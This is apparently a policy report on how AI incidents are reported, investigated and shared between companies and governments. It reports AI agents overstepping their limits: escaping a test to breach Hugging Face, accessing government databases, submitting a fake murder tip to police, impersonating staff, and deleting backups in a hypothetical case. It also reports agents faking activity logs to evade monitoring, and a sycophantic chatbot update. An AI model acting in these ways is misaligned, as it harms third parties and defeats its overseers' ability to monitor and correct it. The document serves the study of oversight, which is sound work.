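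Legal deadlines do not cover the time before a company notices an incident. OpenAI waited a month after noticing the Medicare access in Australia before reporting it. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have had to report by 14 August, and the government would have heard 57 days after the event instead of 84. The same deadline would have cut the delay for the police tip in Philadelphia only from 81 days to 75.

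Better monitoring could save more time. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet unexpectedly. He said this let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another improper access, to a database at the state's crime statistics office. This is OpenAI's own account of one case, but if it is accurate, monitoring cut the wait from months to days even though Australia had not yet passed a reporting law. A reporting duty that did not also require monitoring would give other companies no reason to install the same alarm.

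### Which duties applied

No American state had a reporting law in force when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update or when Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. The EU's reporting requirement for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a month before Anthropic detected the campaign. Whether the campaign counted as a serious incident under that requirement would depend on how badly the victims were harmed, and Anthropic did not name them.

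California's law was already in force when the Hugging Face breach happened. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the law's provision on deception could apply.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the law's exclusion covers only tests designed to draw out deception, and OpenAI was testing the ability to hack. KQED overlooks this limit when it states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the incident met the law's other two conditions, on deception and on risk. In July nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and it was debatable whether one attack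 with limited damage showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Evidence published after the hearing strengthens the case for a report. METR's investigation, released on 26 August, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. On the same day, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. Falsified logs closely resemble deception to defeat monitoring, and OpenAI's description supports the argument about risk. A state lawyer could still reasonably conclude that the damage was too slight to require a report. But Snow answered before the most relevant facts were public, and an agency that only waits for reports has no obvious way to get such facts itself.

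OpenAI notified the EU, though EU law may not have required it to, because the AI Act mainly governs models that companies have put on the European market, and the main model here was for internal research. The date of the notice is not public, so outsiders cannot check it against the deadlines in the Code of Practice.

No reporting duty applied to the Medicare access. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone and would welcome a law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no existing Australian law. No court has considered the question, and the federal police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

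The visa forms and the police tip became public a week before US agencies published their voluntary guidance on control incidents. Hoefer thinks the visa forms look very much like a control incident, since the model had been told to work in a practice environment but used a live government website. The police tip is harder to classify. According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not explicitly barred it from submitting forms. The federal definition depends on the limits the operator set, so Anthropic could argue that its model had crossed none, and a developer that gives its agents vaguer instructions would have fewer incidents to report.

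OpenAI opposed California's first attempt at an AI safety law in 2024 but now wants the current law widened. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company's proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare access. It would exclude the visa forms and the police tip, because anyone can submit those forms, and the deleted backups, because the agent exposed no confidential information. It would also exclude the over-agreeable chatbot. The proposal improves on the present threshold, but it covers only hacks and so would miss much of what goes wrong with released products.

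### What officials say they have received

California has not announced how many reports it has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and that no frontier company had met the thresholds for a report when the law passed. If the state has received no reports, that could be because models are safe, because the threshold is very high or because companies are breaking the law, and outsiders can't tell which.

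California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, even though the state's emergency office thought it didn't have to be reported. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded OpenAI's records, with little success. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the breach, but didn't say which ones.

In October, Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every agency whose website its models had misused. According to The Insider, it did not name them publicly, at the request of those affected. This confidentiality protected the affected organisations more than it protected Anthropic, but the State Department and the Philadelphia police chose to identify themselves. Otherwise, readers of Anthropic's report would have known that a model had submitted forms to government bodies, but not that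 the forms included a murder tip to a police force.

No official gave Anthropic credit for reporting the incidents voluntarily. Within a day the Super Intelligence Force had publicly described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", and the police had criticised the company for being slow. A developer deciding whether to report a similar finding would have seen little encouragement in this response. The episode does not show that disclosure was a mistake, because Anthropic might have been treated worse if the State Department had traced the forms back to it first.

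### When outsiders published first

Outsiders were the first to publish in at least five cases:

- Hugging Face announced the July breach.
- The UK institute reported the incident in its tests of Mythos 5.
- ABC News reported the gym bookings.
- Outside researchers revealed the German wiki on 4 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.
- Third parties reported an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into RubyGems, a library of software packages, before the company acknowledged it.

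The wiki episode is the clearest example of a company staying silent until it had no choice. OpenAI officials knew about it and decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Outsiders also found what may be another case. The Insider reports that Transluce, a research lab, recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that appeared to be OpenAI's.

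In other cases, outsiders sped up the process without being first. Users' complaints helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update within three days. Anthropic publicly reported its first three break-ins nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found the fourth only because it was preparing files for METR. The espionage report is the best example of a company publishing its own finding without visible pressure, although the company had already told some of the victims, any of whom could have made it public.

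In October Trajectory Labs, a small firm that tests AI systems, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes AI benchmarks, tried to break in and impersonated members of its staff. Both organisations held evidence of the incident, and they published accounts on the same day, though no regulator required it. Trajectory's account included its own failures, such as a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that the two organisations were disciplined by the certainty that the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

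His explanation, that companies weigh the downsides of disclosing against the risk of exposure, also fits the larger cases. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach within a day of connecting it to its own agents, when Hugging Face had already made the breach public and called in the police. It took a month to tell the Australian government about an intrusion that the government had not noticed. The difference could also reflect how serious the two events were, since the Medicare intrusion exposed only statistics.

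### Lessons that others could use

Anthropic's search of its own records is the strongest evidence that one developer acted on another's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) refers to OpenAI's announcement of 21 July and encourages other developers to do similar reviews. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, later told the Australian committee that the company had also searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face breach and had found no similar cases on Australian sites. Meta also disclosed break-ins of its own within days of OpenAI's announcement, though it is not clear that the announcement prompted Meta to look for them.

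OpenAI's public post in July contained few technical details. Anthropic learned from it that agents had escaped from a test, which was enough to know where to look, so even a short notice can be valuable if it arrives quickly. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and may have exchanged more in private, but there is no public sign that OpenAI's observations from May reached any other member before July. If they had reached Anthropic, it could have started its search up to two months earlier.

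The incident also led JFrog, a software supplier, to repair a program in which OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws. OpenAI had told JFrog about one of the flaws by 8 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points to JFrog's release notes, which list eight flaws, each with a CVE number and credited to OpenAI. Users can install the corrected version. OpenAI reported a software flaw within days to the company that could fix it, but word of the behaviour that had exposed the flaw did not reach all of the right people inside OpenAI.

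Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline on 28 July, a month before OpenAI's full report. Companies that defend computer systems could use it to learn how such an attack unfolds. OpenAI's report was more useful to people who train models. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the breach, which suggests that agents stuck on impossible tasks were a main cause of the problem. Another developer could quickly act on that finding by removing the tasks that no model can solve, or by giving agents an acceptable way to stop.

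It is much less clear that anyone has. Two months after OpenAI published that finding, Trajectory Labs' agents looked for answers on a live website after being given an impossible task. Trajectory was studying misbehaviour and presumably set the task on purpose, so it may have known the finding well. But its test did not keep the agents away from other people's systems, and the need to do so was the other obvious lesson of July. Epoch has proposed that such tests should, at a minimum, have the consent of those who might be affected, active monitoring and a full report afterwards.

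Lessons from released products are harder to trace from one company to another. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update was specific enough for a rival to check its own use of customers' ratings in training. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, and Anthropic's tests looked for excessive agreement with users. But Anthropic had been publishing research on that problem since 2023, so those tests can't be attributed to OpenAI's explanation. Anthropic's espionage report was informative about the attackers' aims, but security researchers complained that it lacked technical details, such as internet addresses, that they could search for in their own systems.

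### The cases nobody has published

The table includes only incidents that somebody chose to disclose, so the delays may not be typical. Companies may have found other incidents sooner and fixed them without telling anyone, or may never have found them. A company may also have disclosed more incidents because it looks harder for them. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, and that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not mean they had none. OpenAI has said that its six September reports were an initial set and did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents its framework covers.

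The table also overrepresents incidents from tests, because the search began after a breach that started in a test. Companies responded by going through their test records, which they own and can read freely. Searching customers' sessions for similar incidents means going through far more material and intruding on people's privacy, and some of the evidence is on the customers' own computers. An agent that deleted backups at 750 small firms could have caused more loss than all the visa forms and still be missing from the table.

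## Who investigates a report and passes on the lesson

After a developer reports a failure, someone has to find the cause and warn the companies whose products may have the same fault. No public body in the United States, the European Union or Britain has a duty to do both for AI. Companies are less likely to be candid with an agency that can punish them, but a body without that power usually has more trouble obtaining evidence. In October 2026 the White House asked a senior Pentagon official to design the American reporting process. By early December there was no public sign of a finished design.

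### Four possible custodians

Four kinds of organisation could act as the custodian of AI reports.

| Custodian | Companies' trust | Expertise | Power to compel evidence | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Low, because it can fine them | Depends on whom it can hire | Strong | Limited, with no duty to send causes and fixes to other developers |
| Public body that cannot punish, such as Britain's AI Security Institute | Potentially high | Good, if it also tests models | None, unless a law grants it | None, unless a law imposes it |
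| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Fairly high among members | Best on how models work | Only what members accept by contract | None |
| Intelligence or defence agency, such as the NSA | Mixed | Strong on attacks, weaker on ordinary faults | Little over private companies without a new law | None, and much of its work is secret |

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the four examples. It could demand documents from the coding agent's developer and, if those were not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

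The best reason to choose a security agency is that it could connect a report with secret intelligence that no company has seen. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* treats some AI failures as threats to national security. If a foreign government had tricked the coding agent into deleting hospitals' backups, the NSA might recognise the attacker. It would have much less to add if the cause had been a full disk. Security agencies can still warn the public quickly when a case involves no secrets. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, issued the warning about the gym bookings a day after the news report.

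Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill that would make the NSA's review of AI models compulsory and back it with penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. The agency could then compel evidence, but companies would have the same reason to be guarded with it as with a regulator.

### What nine industries suggest

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems try both to learn from failures and to hold companies responsible, because the two aims often call for opposite designs. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, while agencies without enforcement powers tend to run voluntary ones meant for learning. Regulators may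 avoid asking for reports that would make their own oversight look poor.

Companies may still behave differently when they must report to officials who can punish them. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. An AI law with a vague definition of "loss of control" could similarly lead companies to leave incidents unreported.

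Companies don't always trust a reporting system just because the body that runs it is independent and cannot punish them. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for railways, modeled on its system for pilots, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022. Some companies withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective. The figure counts short local lines and national freight carriers equally, so it may understate how many workers could report.

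Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing than the railways to volunteer information, because competition may discourage it and developers have been reluctant to reveal details of their models and training data. Some aviation programmes also depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. The comparison covers only American systems and does not measure whether their benefits exceed their costs, so it is better evidence of which features tend to go together than of which would work for AI.

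A government can receive reports in one place and divide them among several bodies. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each one to the responsible agency. An AI version could send the date and scale of the deletions to a regulator, and the engineers' explanation to a body that cannot punish. Without a single intake point for cyber incidents, at least 22 federal agencies have a combined 45 or more reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

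### The process Emil Michael is designing

The US testing institute, CAISSI, is the obvious candidate for an American custodian with no power to punish, but its position is weak. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

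At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and one of the task force's vice chairs, to design a reporting process, Hoefer recounts. According to Stan, the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Early warning mainly requires prompt notices, and does not require anyone to find the cause of a failure or tell other developers about it.

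The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so Michael cannot compel companies to take part through the task force alone. But in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael says the government could use export controls and other executive tools against companies that refuse to cooperate. Such threats may produce notices, but they are unlikely to make a company's lawyers comfortable with a frank explanation. The Pentagon also buys AI systems, so a developer might worry that it would lose a contract by admitting a fault.

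Reports could also reach prosecutors. The Justice Department's AI task force is the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review. Michael's staff might not pass on every report, but a company would want a written rule on when they could.

Michael seems to prefer a framework that does not depend on Congress. On 4 November he warned that without one, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. His latest publicly known progress came at the task force's meeting on 12 November, where he described his work with AI companies on reporting protocols, according to Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg. Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates for outside auditors, internal controls and board reviews, but CNA's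 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no decision on incident reports.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for its work (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. Companies still need to know who will hold their reports, who else can read them and whether they will learn anything in return. The railways' experience suggests that learning something in return matters a good deal.

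### What an investigator needs

An investigator of the deleted backups would need three kinds of evidence:

- **Records.** *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* separates technical records, such as the agent's actions and any changes to its permissions, from organisational ones, such as design decisions, documented safeguards and approvals. The technical records would show that the agent deleted files when the disk was full. The organisational ones might show who had approved the launch.
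- **Staff.** Only the two engineers can explain why they thought the deletions were too rare to delay the launch.
- **The model.** The investigator needs the exact version that caused the losses, with its instructions and tools, to run it again on a full disk. The developer may have replaced that version weeks earlier.

A company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to create some of these records. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court. The GovAI brief therefore recommends that governments specify which data frontier developers must preserve. It also calls for better ways to trace an agent's actions to the company running it. Hugging Face had to publish its notice in July without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

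Keeping full records of every session would intrude on customers' privacy, because the records can contain personal messages and business secrets. Lawmakers could limit the intrusion by requiring developers to keep full records only for sessions that triggered a warning or a complaint. The rule would need to include complaints because automatic monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

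GovAI's brief proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The main argument for this is that a developer investigating itself has little reason to scrutinize its managers' decisions. It might correctly blame a technical fault, such as a full disk, without examining the decisions that led to it. The main argument against is that outsiders would take months to learn what the developer's engineers already know, by which time the company may have replaced the model.

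Aviation partly solves this problem by having the NTSB lead the investigation while manufacturers and airlines supply experts. According to Wei and Heim, companies are more willing to take part because they get information about the accident. An AI investigator could use the developer's engineers in the same way, as long as the investigator controlled the evidence and wrote the conclusions. It could also publish the likely cause within weeks and finish its study of the company's decisions later.

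In 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from the Georgetown research centre CSET, proposed a safety board to investigate significant AI incidents. The United States already had such a board for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and company experts. It could not compel evidence, but Microsoft cooperated with it, and in 2024 it published a highly critical report on the company's security. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, during another investigation. An AI board would be harder to dismiss if Congress created it by statute.

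The White House accord of September 2026 may bring some outsiders into the companies sooner. Its six signatories agreed to outside audits and evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and CNA reports that they are to hire external auditors by 31 December. An auditor who already knows a company's systems could help investigate a failure. But the auditor's main job is to monitor safety controls, and the company would choose and pay its own investigator.

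### What the Hugging Face reviews left open

Two nonprofit research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test. METR studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. According to GovAI's brief, voluntary investigations of recent incidents, including this breach, produced concrete lessons about building safer systems but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

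Neither organisation had a legal right to OpenAI's evidence or the power to make its employees answer questions. The agents' messages and actions can show how a breach unfolded, but investigators would need interviews and internal company messages to learn why a team that saw an agent reach the internet in May did not alert the people who handled the July incident, or why those people let the tests resume. The public account of those decisions comes mainly from OpenAI.

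The reviews were still much better than nothing, and OpenAI was not obliged to allow them. They would be a less useful model for investigating the deleted backups, because OpenAI ran the test and held most of the records of what its agents did, whereas the coding agent's victims would have much of the evidence on their own computers.

### From a report to a check on adoption

Suppose the coding agent's developer reports the 750 losses to a public body that can demand evidence but cannot impose fines. Investigators run the same version of the agent on a full disk and watch it delete old backups. They read the training records, interview the two engineers and conclude that training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks but did not penalise it for deleting other files.

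The body then alerts every developer of coding agents that some agents delete large, old files when the disk is full, and describes a test for the fault. It doesn't name the company or product. The four rivals run the test and report their results. If two find the same fault, a shared training method may be responsible, and the body has good reason to warn customers too. If none do, the body can close the alert.

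Next, a standards agency revises its guidance so that agents ask a person before deleting anything outside the project folder. Six months later, inspectors repeat the test on the current versions of all five agents.

Counting complaints would be a poor substitute for that last test. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that raw counts cannot show whether an AI system is more harmful than others or just more widely used.

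Only parts of this sequence exist today.

| Step | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the deletions | Voluntary, to CAISSI and the NSA | Compulsory only if the harm is serious enough | No duty specific to AI |
| Independent investigation | No duty | The AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint experts, but need not | No duty; the AI Security Institute can test models if developers agree |
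| De-identified alert to other developers | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Confirmation by rivals | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Revised guidance | Exists, but voluntary | Possible through the Code of Practice | Exists, but voluntary |
| Check on adoption | None across the industry | Possible for one company at a time | None across the industry |

In any of these places, the Frontier Model Forum could alert its six members if its agreement covers the fault. In *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane urged the British government's technology department to build its own capacity to monitor and investigate incidents, and perhaps to start a pilot database.

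An investigator can check whether its recommendations have been adopted without having the power to enforce them. The NTSB cannot order airlines to make changes, but the US Transportation Department must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days, and the NTSB publishes its view of each answer. GovAI's brief proposes a similar system for AI, in which developers plan how to fix failures and someone checks that they carry out the plans. A public list of developers that had passed the full-disk test would put pressure on the others without a fine.

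### Lessons and notices across borders

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 fields, most of them optional, in eight groups:

- basic facts, such as the date and a description;
- the type and severity of the harm;
- the people affected;
- the economic sector;
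- the data and inputs;
- the model;
- the system's task and output; and
- other information.

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the framework is meant to be a global benchmark and uses the OECD's own definition of an incident. That definition includes any harm to property, so all 750 losses would count. It also requires actual harm, so a deletion that the customer's computer blocked would not count.

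A common form would let Japan and France count the same kinds of failure in the same way, but completed forms would mostly serve as notices of failures. None of the form's eight groups is specifically for the cause or the fix, although a diligent reporter could describe them under "other information". The framework also does not oblige anyone to send a completed form to another country.

The G7 countries created the Hiroshima reporting framework, and the OECD runs it, asking AI developers to publish answers about how they manage risks, including how they handle incidents. A company can describe its process in its answers without disclosing any failures. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that ministers' officials updated the framework in May 2026 but the G7 leaders' texts did not mention it. The leaders' discussions on AI did touch on incident sharing.

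Government AI institutes are better placed to exchange lessons because their staff can understand and repeat a technical test. Britain, the United States, Japan and others formed a network of these institutes in November 2024, and members have since tested models together. If the British institute reproduced the full-disk fault, it could send the test to its Japanese counterpart, which could try it on agents sold in Japan. However, the network's public work has mostly been about testing methods, and an institute that received the finding in confidence would need the developer's permission to share it.

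Other industries usually build international channels on top of national ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires a country to have its own reporting system before it can join the agency's. National officials then pass on only the incidents other countries could learn from, according to Wei and Heim. Pesticide reports similarly move up through five levels, from local to international. AI has few national systems to do this filtering, so a new international channel would carry little except notices.

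The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. They will most likely use it to prevent dangerous misunderstandings. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power network, for example, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. That notice could be very valuable even if it didn't explain the fault. Neither government is likely to use the channel to explain how its companies train their agents, so a Chinese developer with the full-disk fault would probably have to learn about it from a public report.
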